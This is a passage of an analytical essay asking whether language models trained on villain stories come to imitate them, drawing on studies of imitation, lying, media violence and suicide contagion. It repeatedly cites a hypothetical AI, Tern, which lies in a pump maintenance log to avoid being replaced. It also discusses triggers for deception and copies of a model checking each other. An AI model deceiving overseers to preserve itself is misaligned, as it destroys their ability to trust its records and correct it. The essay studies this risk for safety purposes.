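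Krause and Appel then tried to produce the effect by having another 103 students read either an enthusiastic or a scathing review before the diligent story. The good review made readers somewhat more absorbed but did not change their self-ratings. The correlation between absorption and conscientiousness, which had been fairly strong among readers of the same story in the first experiment, was now too weak to distinguish from zero, although the second experiment had enough participants to detect a correlation as strong as the original. When Krause and Appel pooled the two experiments, the correlation was a modest 0.25.

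The first experiment's results also have a simpler explanation. Students may find a character more absorbing when the character is about as hard-working or as lazy as they are. This would produce the same pattern even if the story changed nobody, and it would explain why the two groups' averages were so close. Krause and Appel measured conscientiousness only after the reading, so their data can't rule this out.

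### Why people like villains who resemble them

There is good evidence that people choose characters who resemble them, including wicked ones. In *Can Bad Be Good?* (2020), Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker analysed data from CharacTour, a website whose 232,000 registered users rate their own personalities and become fans of fictional characters. The more strongly a character showed a trait, the larger the share of that character's fans who claimed the same trait. This was true of heroes and villains, and The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that the pattern was stronger for villains. Compared with other characters, villains also had more fans who described themselves as dishonest, manipulative or selfish.

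The data show only which people like which villains, so they don't establish that villains corrupt their admirers. Manipulative people may just enjoy watching manipulation. Krause and Rucker interpret the finding as evidence of attraction. In real life, people tend to avoid comparing themselves with bad people who resemble them, because the comparison is unpleasant. Krause and Rucker suggest that fiction makes the comparison safe.

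Five experiments with 1,685 people in total tested this. Kellogg Insight's *When Do We Identify with the Bad Guy?* (2020) describes one in which 397 people rated their interest in a film on a seven-point scale. When they imagined watching alone, hearing that they were uncannily similar to the villain raised their interest from 3.99 to 4.42. Others read that people who are alike in one way are often alike in others, then imagined watching on a first date. Hearing about the similarity lowered their interest from 3.40 to 2.77, because they feared what a date might conclude from it.

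This complicates the idea that readers are safe because they know a story is invented. In Krause and Rucker's account, that knowledge makes people less defensive than they are around real wrongdoers, so they can dwell on what they have in common with a villain. This may be harmless, and they might even learn something unflattering about themselves. None of these experiments measured whether anyone became more selfish afterwards.

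Antiheroes raise a different problem from Iago, because audiences often take their side, whereas Iago's admirers don't even excuse him. Many viewers of *Breaking Bad* wanted Walter White, a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug manufacturer, to escape the police. The media psychologist Arthur Raney has argued that viewers often decide early on whom they like and then interpret that character's actions generously, finding excuses where they need them. On this account, affection for the character alters the moral judgement. But a viewer who excuses White's first killing has changed her judgement of one fictional man, and she could still want the police to arrest a real drug dealer in her neighbourhood.

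Brain scans also provide evidence that people connect characters with themselves. Broom, Chavez and Wagner (2021), in *Becoming the King in the North*, scanned 19 fans of *Game of Thrones* while they thought about themselves, nine friends and nine characters from the series. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the characters included Cersei Lannister, a ruthless queen, and the schemer Littlefinger. Fans who tended to immerse themselves in characters had more similar brain activity when thinking about the characters and about themselves. This link was stronger for the character they felt closest to than for the one they felt least close to.

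Broom and colleagues conclude that people incorporate characters they identify with into their idea of themselves. But fans may instead have picked favourites who were already like them. The scans can't rule this out, because nobody scanned the fans before they had seen the series. Even if the series did change how someone thinks about Cersei, that would not mean they had become more likely to behave like her.

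### How much of the first premise survives

These experiments do not contradict the first premise of the villain-reading argument, that readers rarely become like villains. None of them shows a reader turning into a villain, and the reported shifts are mostly small, brief and hard to reproduce. The longest interval between reading and measurement was about a week, in the voting experiment.

But most of them measured traits and behaviour other than villainy, such as introversion, voting, femininity and conscientiousness. Meier is the closest to a villain, but Appel tested the story's readers on general knowledge, not on whether they had become more hostile to immigrants or readier to fight. Krause and Appel also discuss a suggestion by Maja Djikic and Keith Oatley that many small disturbances to a reader's personality could add up to a permanent change over years of reading. An experiment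 that ends the same afternoon can't detect that. Everyday experience is better evidence for the premise here, since many people read crime novels and few of them commit murder, though it wouldn't reveal subtler changes.

The experiments suggest that thinking about oneself may limit a character's influence. Readers changed less when a mirror reminded them of themselves, and possibly when they looked for differences between themselves and the character. Both effects depend on the reader having a self to be reminded of or to compare with the character.

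These studies don't clearly predict how a story would affect a reader who closely resembles the villain, as a language model in the role of an AI resembles Tern. Having something in common with the character made the story more influential for the readers in Ohio and apparently less influential for the mothers.

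## Learning how to do something without doing it

Someone who has read two hundred crime novels could explain how a poisoner arranges an alibi or why an embezzler never takes a holiday, even though she has never committed either crime. Psychologists distinguish between acquiring a behaviour, which means becoming able to reproduce it, and performing it.

The villain-reading argument depends on the distinction between learning and performance, because its first premise, that readers rarely become like villains, is about performance. Readers may learn a great deal from villains but not act on it because they have a conscience, fear prison or don't want to hurt anyone. If so, a model could learn the same things from the same books, and its safety would depend on whether anything comparable kept it from acting on them.

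The psychologist Albert Bandura did the best-known work on the subject. In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), he points out that the only way to find out whether a rat has learned a maze is to run it through the maze, whereas a person who has watched somebody else solve it can describe the turns. In his account, imitation requires attention, memory, the necessary physical skills and a reason to act. For example, a small child may know how to drive a car from watching but be too short to reach the controls. Bandura thought that the basic process was the same whether people learned from live demonstrations, pictures or words, so his theory also covers books. His famous experiments, however, used live adults and films.

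### The inflatable doll

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. They divided the children into three groups of 24, matched by ratings of how aggressive the children usually were.

Each child in one group sat making potato prints while an adult across the room played with a construction set. After about a minute, the adult turned to a five-foot inflatable "Bobo doll" and attacked it for the rest of the ten-minute session. Children are likely to punch such a doll anyway, so the adult also did things they probably wouldn't think of. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it round the room, while saying things like "Pow". A second group saw the adult quietly assemble the construction set and ignore the doll, and a third saw no adult.

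The experimenter then deliberately annoyed all the children by letting them start playing with a fire engine and other attractive toys before telling them she was saving these for other children. Finally, each child spent 20 minutes in another room without the adult they had watched. The room contained a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons and a tea set.

Of the 24 children who had seen the attack, 22 copied the adult's unusual acts. In the other groups, about 70% of children did nothing that counted as imitation. About a third of those who had seen the attack also repeated the adult's milder comments, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no child in the other groups said. Nobody had rewarded the adult or the children, and the children had not been able to practise, so they must have learned by watching.

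It is less clear that they had become more aggressive in general. They did not punch the doll or play with the guns significantly more than the others. They hit other objects with the mallet 20 times on average, compared with 13 for children who had seen no adult, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that children pick up particular acts than that watching violence makes them violent people, which is closer to what people mean by becoming like a villain.

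Bandura's team repeated the experiment with films in 1963, using 96 children. According to Themantic Education, a publisher of psychology teaching materials, the children averaged 83 aggressive acts after watching a live adult, 92 after a film of an adult and 99 after a film of a cartoon character. Children who watched none of these averaged 54. Bandura had expected less realistic characters to have less influence.

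A later account, reprinted by the online course provider Alison, describes the cartoon as a "somewhat weaker teacher but an equally effective disinhibitor", meaning that children copied the character's particular acts less but it loosened their restraint on aggression just as much. This suggests that a story may also affect conduct by making something the reader already knew how to do feel more acceptable, even if it teaches her no new technique.

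### Rewards and punishments for somebody else

In another experiment in 1963, Bandura and his colleagues divided 80 children into four groups. One group watched a five-minute television programme in which a man attacks another man and triumphs, and a second saw a version in which the attacker is severely punished. A third watched the two men play energetically but peacefully, and the fourth saw no programme. Children who saw the attacker win imitated him more than those who saw him punished. Bandura and his colleagues called for further research to separate learning from performance, because the children who saw him punished might have learned just as much but held back.

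Bandura tested this in 1965 with 66 children, who watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll. In one version, another adult praised the attacker and gave him sweets; in a second, the attacker was scolded and beaten; and in a third, nothing happened to him. When the children then played freely, those who had seen the punishment imitated him less than the others did. The difference was especially large among girls.

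Next, the experimenter offered the children stickers and juice for each of the attacker's acts they could reproduce. The three groups now did equally well, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. The children who had seen the attacker punished had learned as much as the others.

Bandura's result suggests that a villain's bad end gives the audience a reason not to copy the villain but does not stop them learning how, so it may not make the story as safe as people often assume. Children who saw no consequences for the attacker imitated him about as much as those who saw him rewarded, perhaps because they took the lack of punishment as permission. In the story about Tern, the pump controller is even rewarded for lying, since Osman crosses its replacement off his list.

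In the second test, an adult offered the children juice and stickers and asked them to demonstrate what they had seen. A child who obliges is doing something like what an actor does when he plays Iago, so the result doesn't show that a small bribe can turn a child violent. The test measured what the children were able to do, though they could also tell from the request that nobody would mind.

### Why the doll is a poor test of aggression

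A Bobo doll is made to be hit, and hitting it hurts nobody. Its novelty may have mattered too. In a later comparison, children who had never played with one were up to five times as likely to imitate the adult as children who had. The children new to the doll may have thought the adult was showing them how it worked.

The children may also have tried to do what the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the 1961 experiment, the experimenter stayed in the room because some children would not remain there alone. She did paperwork, but a four-year-old who had just watched one adult hit a doll with a mallet, and then followed another adult to a doll and a mallet, could reasonably conclude that hitting was expected. Some children still objected to the behaviour of the woman who hit the doll, and one said that "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies".

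The test also took place within minutes of the demonstration. ShortCutsTV's *Bandura, Ross & Ross (1961) then and now* (2011) describes a 2009 experiment on violent videos that measured aggression partly by how much hot sauce people gave to someone who disliked spicy food. The effect of the videos faded very quickly. Experiments like these can't settle whether years of violent media make whole populations more violent.

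These criticisms weaken claims about aggression more than they weaken Bandura's claim about learning, because even a child who was only trying to please the experimenter had to remember what the adult did with the mallet.

### Pinocchio and the cherry tree

Lying to avoid trouble is a minor but real form of misconduct, and it is what Tern did. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether stories about honesty and lying affect whether children lie this way. The study gave 268 Canadian children aged three to seven a chance to cheat in a guessing game.

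The children sat with their backs to a table and identified toys by sound, such as a duck that quacked. For the last toy, the experimenter played music from a greeting card, which gave no clue to what the toy was. The experimenter told each child not to look and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked.

When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy and read the child a picture book. Sixty children heard "Pinocchio", in which a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. Another 62 heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which a boy lies until nobody believes him and a wolf eats him. Sixty heard "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which George admits to cutting down a tree and his father praises his honesty. The remaining 86 heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which isn't about lying. The experimenter then asked each child to tell the truth about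 whether they had peeked.

Lee and colleagues expected all three stories about honesty or lying to reduce lying, but only the one about George Washington did. They describe the effect as a modest fall in lying, of about 18%. The odds make it sound larger, because the odds that a child who had peeked would lie were about a third as high after the Washington story as after "The Tortoise and the Hare".

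To find out why this story worked, they read another 60 children a version with a different ending. George denies cutting down the tree, his father finds out, and George loses his axe and learns that his father is very disappointed in him. Children who heard this version were not significantly more honest than those who had heard the tortoise story.

Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty works better than warning against lying. Young children usually want to please adults, and George's father shows them that a confession can do that. Bandura's work suggests another explanation. The original story demonstrates how to own up after doing something wrong, which is what the experimenter was about to ask the children to do, while "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" mainly demonstrate lying. Also, a story about a liar who gets caught gives a child who thinks nobody saw her peek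 little reason to confess.

The altered ending can't separate these explanations because it removed both the praise and the confession. Lee and colleagues also compared each version with the tortoise story but did not report a direct test of one ending against the other. The instructions may be a problem too. Before asking about the peeking, the experimenter told children who had heard the original story to be like George. The second experiment supposedly changed only the story, so if she used the same words, she was asking children to tell the truth and to imitate a boy who had just lied.

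The main finding has some later support. McGill University's *Victoria Talwar, ECP, Publishes Paper in Developmental Psychology* reports that combining an example of honesty with its good consequences reduced lying at every age tested. But Lee and colleagues tested children only immediately after the story, and don't know whether the story would have worked without the instruction to be like George.

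The results for "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" support the villain-reading argument a little. Both stories are about liars, and neither detectably made children lie more. But both present lying as wrong, and the experimenter had told the children not to be like the main character. A story about a successful liar whom everyone admires would have been a harder test.

A lie from a real adult may have more influence than one in a story. In Hays and Carver's *Follow the liar* (2014), an adult lied to half of the children before they all had a chance to peek at a toy. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* reports that school-age children who had been lied to were more likely to peek and to lie about it, but three- and four-year-olds were not. Children can lie from the age of two or three, so the older ones already knew how. They may have decided that lying was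 acceptable around these people.

### Raccoons who share

Experiments on sharing also measure performance, since every child already knows how to hand over a sticker. Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018), in *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?*, read one of three books to each of 96 children aged four to six. The first was about a selfish raccoon who learns to share, the second told the same story with human characters, and the third was about seeds. Before and after the reading, the children could give some of their stickers to another child.

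Children gave more after the human story and less after the raccoon story. Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* notes that children who heard about seeds also gave less the second time, so the raccoon story probably didn't make children selfish. Among those who heard it, the children who saw such animals as more like people shared more. The researchers suggest that the others didn't see the raccoon as similar to themselves.

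In *The Animals in Moral Tales*, Russell and Cain repeated the comparison with 179 children aged three to seven in rural English schools. They also wrote versions of both books in which the main character was too busy rather than too selfish. The table gives the average number of stickers, out of ten, that children donated.

| Story | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, sharing | 1.84 | 2.30 | +0.45 |
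| Animals, being busy | 1.64 | 2.11 | +0.48 |
| Humans, sharing | 2.41 | 3.39 | +0.98 |
| Humans, being busy | 2.11 | 2.33 | +0.22 |

Donations rose most after the sharing story with human characters, as Larsen and colleagues would have predicted. But individual children varied so much that the difference could be due to chance, and the main analysis found no reliable effect of the characters, the theme or the combination of the two. The experiment therefore didn't confirm the original finding, but it didn't rule it out either.

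Other attempts to encourage sharing with stories have had mixed results. Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, found that children shared no more after a personalised sharing story than after an ordinary sharing story or an unrelated one. Russell and Cain also describe a study of Chinese children, who shared more after stories about generous animals whether or not the story ended well for the generous character. This suggests that children don't always need a human character or a happy outcome for a story to influence them.

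### Knowing about deception and deceiving

The corresponding distinction for a language model is between knowing about deception and tending to deceive. Developers can test the two separately. They can test the model's knowledge by asking how a pump controller might hide a failure, and its tendency by putting it in charge of a realistic maintenance log and giving it a reason to falsify an entry. A model could do very well on the first test and never lie on the second, and its knowledge would be useful for detecting fraud.

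Learning how to do something and doing it may be harder to separate in a model than in a child, however. The children in Bandura's experiments did nothing to the doll while they were learning, and what they did later depended partly on what they wanted. For a base model continuing Tern's story, learning Tern's lie and becoming more likely to produce it are the same change. That change could still be as harmless as a child demonstrating what they had learned in exchange for juice, if it affects only how the model writes stories. Only experiments on models can show whether it also affects the assistant persona.

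Bandura's 1965 result is also a reason to interpret tests cautiously. Someone who watched only the free play might have concluded that the children who saw the punishment had learned less. Similarly, a model's honesty in ordinary tests does not show what it has learned from stories, or what it would do with that knowledge if it had a strong reason to lie.

Rewards don't necessarily work the same way in people and language models. Bandura thought that rewards influence people mainly by changing what they expect, so a child can know how to hit the doll but choose not to because she expects a scolding. In post-training, reinforcement changes the model's parameters directly. This might produce a model that can describe a lie but doesn't tell one, but the experiments on children don't show that it does.

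## What media research finds across whole populations

A laboratory experiment can show that a child copies an adult's attack on a doll, but the first premise of the villain-reading argument is about how stories affect millions of people over many years. Researchers have looked for such effects in police records, death statistics and surveys of teenagers. On average, violent games and films seem to make people only slightly more violent, if at all, which mostly supports the premise. But in a few cases a film or news story probably contributed to deaths, and an average can easily hide such cases.

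### Violent games and everyday aggression

Much of the dispute about violent media concerns video games, where players carry out the violence themselves. In *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, Anderson and colleagues (2010) combined laboratory experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. They concluded that violent games are "a causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and for reduced empathy. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) replied that this analysis had several methodological problems and that other recent reviews had found little evidence of a link with the most serious kinds of aggression.

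Experiments can't settle this, because researchers can't let people really hurt each other in a laboratory. In one-off surveys, a link between violent games and aggression may simply mean that aggressive teenagers prefer violent games. Both sides have therefore turned to studies in which researchers ask teenagers what they play, measure their aggression, and measure it again months or years later. If the players of violent games have become more aggressive than others who started out equally aggressive, the games may be responsible.

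*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 such studies and found a small effect. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples, including some newer ones, and found a smaller effect, which was close to zero in the better-designed studies.

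| Estimate | Samples | Effect size | Chance that the heavier player is later the more aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues, allowing for earlier aggression | 24 | 0.106 | about 53% |
| Prescott and colleagues, with all available controls | 24 | 0.078 | about 52% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 28 | 0.059 | about 52% |
| Drummond and colleagues, better-designed studies | 10 | 0.012 | just over 50% |

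The last column compares two hypothetical teenagers who are alike in the ways the researchers controlled for, but one plays more violent games. As in the earlier table on stories and beliefs, 50% would mean no effect. The conversion to percentages treats the effect sizes as ordinary correlations.

The two teams' overall figures are close, so they disagree mainly about how to interpret such a small effect. Drummond and colleagues argue that poor methods produced much of it. Studies that let researchers choose how to score aggression found an average effect of 0.113, compared with 0.026 for those using a fixed, standard measure. Studies whose authors cited no research against their own view also found larger effects than the rest.

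The result for standard measures is the stronger argument. Poor measurement adds noise, which usually hides a real connection, so a real effect should have been easier to see with better measures, but the effect was smaller in the studies that used them. Still, the figure for the better-designed studies comes from an exploratory analysis of only ten samples. Ferguson has also argued this side of the dispute for years, and his were the only two studies in the set with an analysis plan registered in advance. Both found no effect.

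The teams also differ over how small an effect must be to stop mattering. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to be practically meaningful. They admit that this threshold is debatable, as one reviewer wanted it at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2. They also found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, which counts against the common argument that small effects matter because they build up over years of play.

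Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, avoided several common weaknesses. They used official age ratings to measure how violent each game was, and they asked the carers of 1,004 British teenagers, rather than the teenagers themselves, about aggressive behaviour in the past month. They found no link between violent games and aggression. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* gives the usual reply, that some studies will inevitably miss an effect that is not large. A survey of about a thousand people would detect a correlation of 0.10 almost nine times out of ten, but one of 0.06 slightly less than half the time. The British result is therefore good evidence against a correlation of 0.10 or more, but only weak evidence against a smaller one.

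Both sides' figures support the first premise. Even if Prescott and colleagues are right, guessing which of two teenagers will be more aggressive from which one plays violent games more is barely better than tossing a coin.

### Fewer assaults on the night of the film

Police record crime whether or not anyone is studying it, which gives crime data an advantage over questionnaires. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared daily assault figures in the United States from 1995 to 2004 with the audiences for violent films. Some weekends had a blockbuster like *Hannibal*, about a cannibalistic murderer, and others had almost nothing violent. For every million people who watched violent films, violent crime that evening fell by 1.1% to 1.3%.

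In a 2008 working paper, Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. The fall in assaults was even larger between midnight and six in the morning, after the films had ended. Non-violent films had no reliable effect. They found no rise in assaults over the following days or weeks that offset the fall, though their method can't detect effects over years.

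The study's main explanation is voluntary incapacitation. Young men commit a large share of assaults and especially like violent films, and while they are watching *Hannibal* they can't start a fight in a bar. They also drink less than they would have in the bar, which may be why assaults stay lower after the film ends. Assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell by more than others, as this explanation predicts.

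These results are compatible with experiments in which violent clips make people more aggressive. An experimenter compares a violent film with a harmless one, whereas studies of crime figures compare it with whatever the audience would otherwise have done that evening. Dahl and DellaVigna found indirect evidence that the most violent films make viewers more aggressive. These films attract the most crime-prone audiences, so they should prevent the most assaults by keeping those audiences out of bars. However, assaults after midnight fell by 1.9% per million viewers of strongly violent films and by 2.1% per million viewers of mildly violent ones.

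A national average can also hide opposite local effects. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* reports that violent films were associated with less violent crime in some local markets, more in others and no detectable change in the rest. This is weak evidence because the source is an undated seminar abstract.

For the villain-reading argument, the reason crime fell matters more than the fall itself. The films seem to have helped because people spent the evening at the cinema instead of doing something more dangerous. Training a model on the script of *Hannibal* has no similar benefit, since it doesn't keep the model away from a more dangerous activity.

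### "The Birth of a Nation"

The strongest historical case against the premise is D. W. Griffith's 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation*, which is set during the American Civil War and its aftermath. It depicts Black men as sexual predators and the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist terror organisation, as the heroes who stop them. About ten million Americans saw the film in its first two years. The Klan had broken up in the 1870s, but a preacher named William Simmons refounded it months after the premiere, and by 1924 it had more than four million members.

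*The Birth of a Nation* (Ang, 2023) compared lynchings in each county before and after the film of the same name arrived. The film needed an orchestra and special equipment, so companies took it from town to town for almost five years, which made the comparison possible. In the six months before it arrived, the more than 600 counties that eventually showed it had two lynchings between them. In the month after it arrived, the rate of lynchings was about four times the usual level.

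This estimate depends on very few events, since only 15 of those counties had a lynching or race riot in the year after the film arrived. It narrowly misses statistical significance by the usual test. Ang also reassigned the film's arrival dates at random 500 times, and only two of the reshuffles produced a larger jump in lynchings. No similar rise followed *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy from 1918.

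Ang found that by 1930, a Klan chapter had formed in 56% of the counties that had shown the film and 25% of those that hadn't. But the counties that showed it were bigger and more urban, and may have been more likely to get a chapter anyway. Ang tried to correct for this by using only the differences in screenings that came from whether a county already had a theatre in 1914. Ang estimates that showing the film raised the chance of a chapter by about 66 percentage points. In Kansas, where the governor banned the film, counties with theatres were no more likely than others to get a chapter.

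Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, rejects the whole analysis as "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. There is reason to be careful with the 66-point estimate, which is about twice the simple difference between the two groups of counties. Ang suggests that the simple difference is too low, partly because the records miss some screenings and partly because distributors favoured wealthy areas, where the Klan recruited less. That may be right, but getting from one number to the other requires several assumptions.

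Some evidence of imitation doesn't depend on the statistics. The original Klan did not burn crosses and had no standard white uniform. The new Klan adopted both after they appeared in the film. Simmons advertised for recruits next to the film's showtimes in the Atlanta newspapers. These facts show that the new Klan borrowed from the film and used it to recruit, but not how many of its members would have joined a similar organisation without the film.

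*Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) found that the film also made public language more patriotic and less divisive, increased military enlistment and brought former Civil War enemies closer together culturally. The reconciliation the film promoted was between white Northerners and white Southerners.

In this history, audiences cheered the Klansmen and some went on to join the Klan. They imitated characters the film presents as heroes, and nobody imitated its villains. The first premise therefore still holds if a villain is someone the story presents as wrong. But many stories of misbehaviour present the wrongdoing with approval, and a developer's training text will include admiring accounts of the Klan as well as crime novels.

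Part of the film's effect may not carry over to models, because a model in training is not part of an audience. Lynchings and Klan chapters both need groups of people, and Ang suggests that a cheering audience may have shown racists how many of their neighbours agreed with them.

### Suicide after news and drama

Research on suicide is relevant here because it tests whether people imitate an extreme act by someone they have read about or watched. People who die by suicide are not villains. Researchers call such imitation the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero takes his own life. The novel's publication reportedly led to similar deaths among young men in Europe.

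The best evidence concerns news reports. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) pooled 14 studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* and found that suicides rose by 13% (margin of error 8% to 18%) in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide. They found no increase after general reporting on suicide, which includes articles about people unknown to the public and articles about suicide as a whole. They also saw signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true figure may be lower.

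There is less evidence about fiction. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only six usable studies of deaths, four of which had serious weaknesses. The other two concerned *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a teenage girl's suicide. Together they indicate an 18% rise in suicides among young people in the United States and Canada after its release. Two of the reviewers had led these studies. The statistics cover all young people, so nobody knows whether those who died had seen the series.

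Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues also found a rise in suicides among young Americans after the release, but Daniel Romer reanalysed their data and argued that this rise was hard to separate from an increase that had already begun. His objection doesn't apply directly to the 18% figure, because the studies behind it adjusted for long-term trends. Still, two studies of one series are not much evidence about fiction in general. An earlier review by Ferguson, who also takes the sceptical side on video games, found no evidence that fictional portrayals lead to imitation. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that the review mixed very different kinds of study and left out several important ones.

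The outcome a story presents seems to matter a great deal. Critics of *13 Reasons Why* complained that it made asking for help look useless and suggested that a suicide might do other people good. Stories about people who get through a crisis may reduce suicidal thoughts. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who despairs until three boys remind him of another way out. Sisask and Värnik (2012) note in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* that researchers have studied this protective effect less than the harmful one.

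### When people follow the example

The Klan film and the reports of celebrity suicides have little in common as stories, but in both cases the audience could see themselves in the person they followed. White audiences watched white heroes, and a review of 108 papers, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021), reports that imitation of suicides depends strongly on shared nationality, age and gender. Likeness did not have a consistent influence in the experiments on individual readers, which measured much milder changes.

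The person also had the audience's approval, or at least some glamour. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found the largest increases after the deaths of entertainers. In their later review, they mention research that found no increase when the public considered the dead celebrity a villain. This supports the first premise unusually directly, because it compares admired people with villains who did the same thing.

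Finally, some of the audience were already in a position to act, whereas most readers of murder mysteries do not want to kill anyone. White mobs of the 1910s could usually expect to go unpunished. Any large audience also includes people already thinking about suicide; one American survey estimated that 4% of adults had seriously considered it in the past year.

These conclusions were drawn in hindsight from a few cases, and plenty of stories with glamorous wrongdoers have no known imitators. Still, the cases suggest a reason to worry about the story of Tern, the lying pump controller. Tern is an AI, its lie succeeds, and a developer may put a model that learned from the story in charge of a real maintenance log.

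### One case in 100,000

Suppose ten million people see a film and it leads one in every 100,000 of them, or 100 people, to commit a serious assault they would not otherwise have committed. A researcher who follows 1,000 of the viewers has about a 1% chance of including any of those 100. With 21,000 viewers, roughly the total number of young people in Drummond and colleagues' samples, the chance is only about 19%.

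Finding one such person wouldn't help much either, because nobody could tell that person's assault from the ones that would have happened anyway. Even with perfect data on ten million viewers and ten million similar people who had not seen the film, the correlation between seeing it and committing one of these extra assaults would be about 0.002. That is less than a fortieth of the 0.10 that Drummond and colleagues set as the smallest meaningful effect. Their threshold makes sense for deciding whether games make teenagers in general more aggressive, but applying it here would mean dismissing 100 serious assaults as noise.

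Media reports of suicide also leave nearly everyone unharmed, but they can lead to many deaths across a whole population. An earlier review of ten studies, which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe, estimated 2.6 extra suicides per million people in the month after reports of a celebrity's suicide. That is about one person in 385,000, or roughly 860 deaths in a country of 330 million. The later review found a somewhat smaller effect, but even half that number would be a terrible toll. Researchers could detect the effect only because they had death records for whole countries and knew exactly when each story appeared.

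So the average results are compatible with rare but serious harm, though they are not evidence that violent games cause any. The word "rarely" in the first premise also holds for people who hear about a celebrity's death, but the deaths that follow among them still matter.

### One learner with many copies

Ten million people who see a film have different histories. A few may be vulnerable to its influence, but the average effect is low because the others are less affected. Ten million deployed copies of a language model all have the same parameters, so any effect of training is present in every copy.

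Suppose a model is like one viewer picked at random from the audience in the example, with a one in 100,000 chance that the story makes it dangerous. Across ten million copies of the model, the expected number of dangerous copies is 100, the same as the number of dangerous viewers. But the film would produce about 100 dangerous viewers every time, whereas the model would almost always produce no dangerous copies and, very rarely, ten million. Evidence that nearly all human readers are unaffected would do little to reassure someone facing the risk that every copy is dangerous.

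A model is not a randomly chosen human, and its copies don't all do the same thing, because they meet different users and their choice of words is partly random. Training on stories might instead leave every copy with a tendency to lie in one conversation out of 100,000. The lies would then be scattered much like the assaults after the film, but because situations differ rather than because people do.

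Even then, the lies might come in clusters. If a plan to replace the AI triggers the lie, as it did for Tern, every research station that files such a plan in the same month could get a false pump record. Anyone who discovers the trigger could also reuse it on any copy. Human society has some protection against this, because when a film inflames a man, most of his friends and colleagues have not reacted as he did, and some of them may stop him. But a second copy of the model, set to check the first one's records, may have the same fault.

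Having a single learner also has advantages. A developer can examine one model before its release, whereas nobody can examine ten million filmgoers before a premiere. If the model lies in one of every 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie, and computers can run these automatically. This works only if the tests include the situations that set off the lie and the model behaves in them as it would in real use. If the developer finds the fault and can correct it, the correction can go to every copy.

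## What keeps fiction apart from the self in people

The second premise of the villain-reading argument is that certain features of human reading explain why readers rarely become like villains. People who make the argument seldom say which features they mean. They need some account of the fiction–self boundary, which is whatever stops the beliefs, aims and habits of a fictional character from becoming the reader's own. There are five main candidates:

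1. Readers mark the story as make-believe.
2. They remember that an idea came from a story.
3. They judge the villain morally.
4. They already have a character of their own, which formed earlier and which daily life continues to shape.
5. Nobody asks them to play the villain's part.

### Marking the story as make-believe

Adults easily separate stories from reality. Children start to pretend at roughly 18 to 24 months, when they are still learning what things are, and in *Pretense and Representation* (1987) the psychologist Alan Leslie asked why this doesn't ruin their understanding of the world. Suppose a girl of that age pretends that a shell is a cup. If her mind linked the shell to her idea of a cup the way it links real cups, the idea would come to include shells, and eventually she couldn't pretend that a shell was a cup because she would believe it was one. Leslie calls this problem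 representational abuse. Watching other people pretend would also confuse a child who took everything literally. If she saw her mother talking into a banana, she would form false beliefs about bananas or about her mother.

Leslie's solution is decoupling, in which the child's mind copies a thought such as "this is a banana" and puts the copy inside something like quotation marks. The child can then change the copy to "this banana is a telephone", while the original thought stays unchanged and still guides what she does with bananas. Sentences about what people think work similarly, because "John believes the cat is white" can be true whatever colour the cat is.

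The child can also reason within the pretence. If she pretends that an empty cup contains tea and turns it over, she can use what she knows about real liquids to conclude that the table is wet. Leslie proposes that anything she infers from a pretend thought remains pretend, so she doesn't expect to find a real puddle. Likewise, someone reading about Tern can work out that Ruth will now trust the pump, without concluding that anyone real will.

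The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich offer a different explanation in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (a shorter version appeared in 2000). They suggest that the mind has a separate store for pretence, the Possible World Box, which holds descriptions of how things would be if some assumption were true. When a game begins, the assumption goes into the store along with all the player's beliefs that don't conflict with it. Ordinary reasoning then fills in the rest. Afterwards the player remembers what happened in the game but doesn't believe it really happened. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment in which all the three-year-olds could recall what they had pretended earlier, but most could not yet recall having held a false belief.

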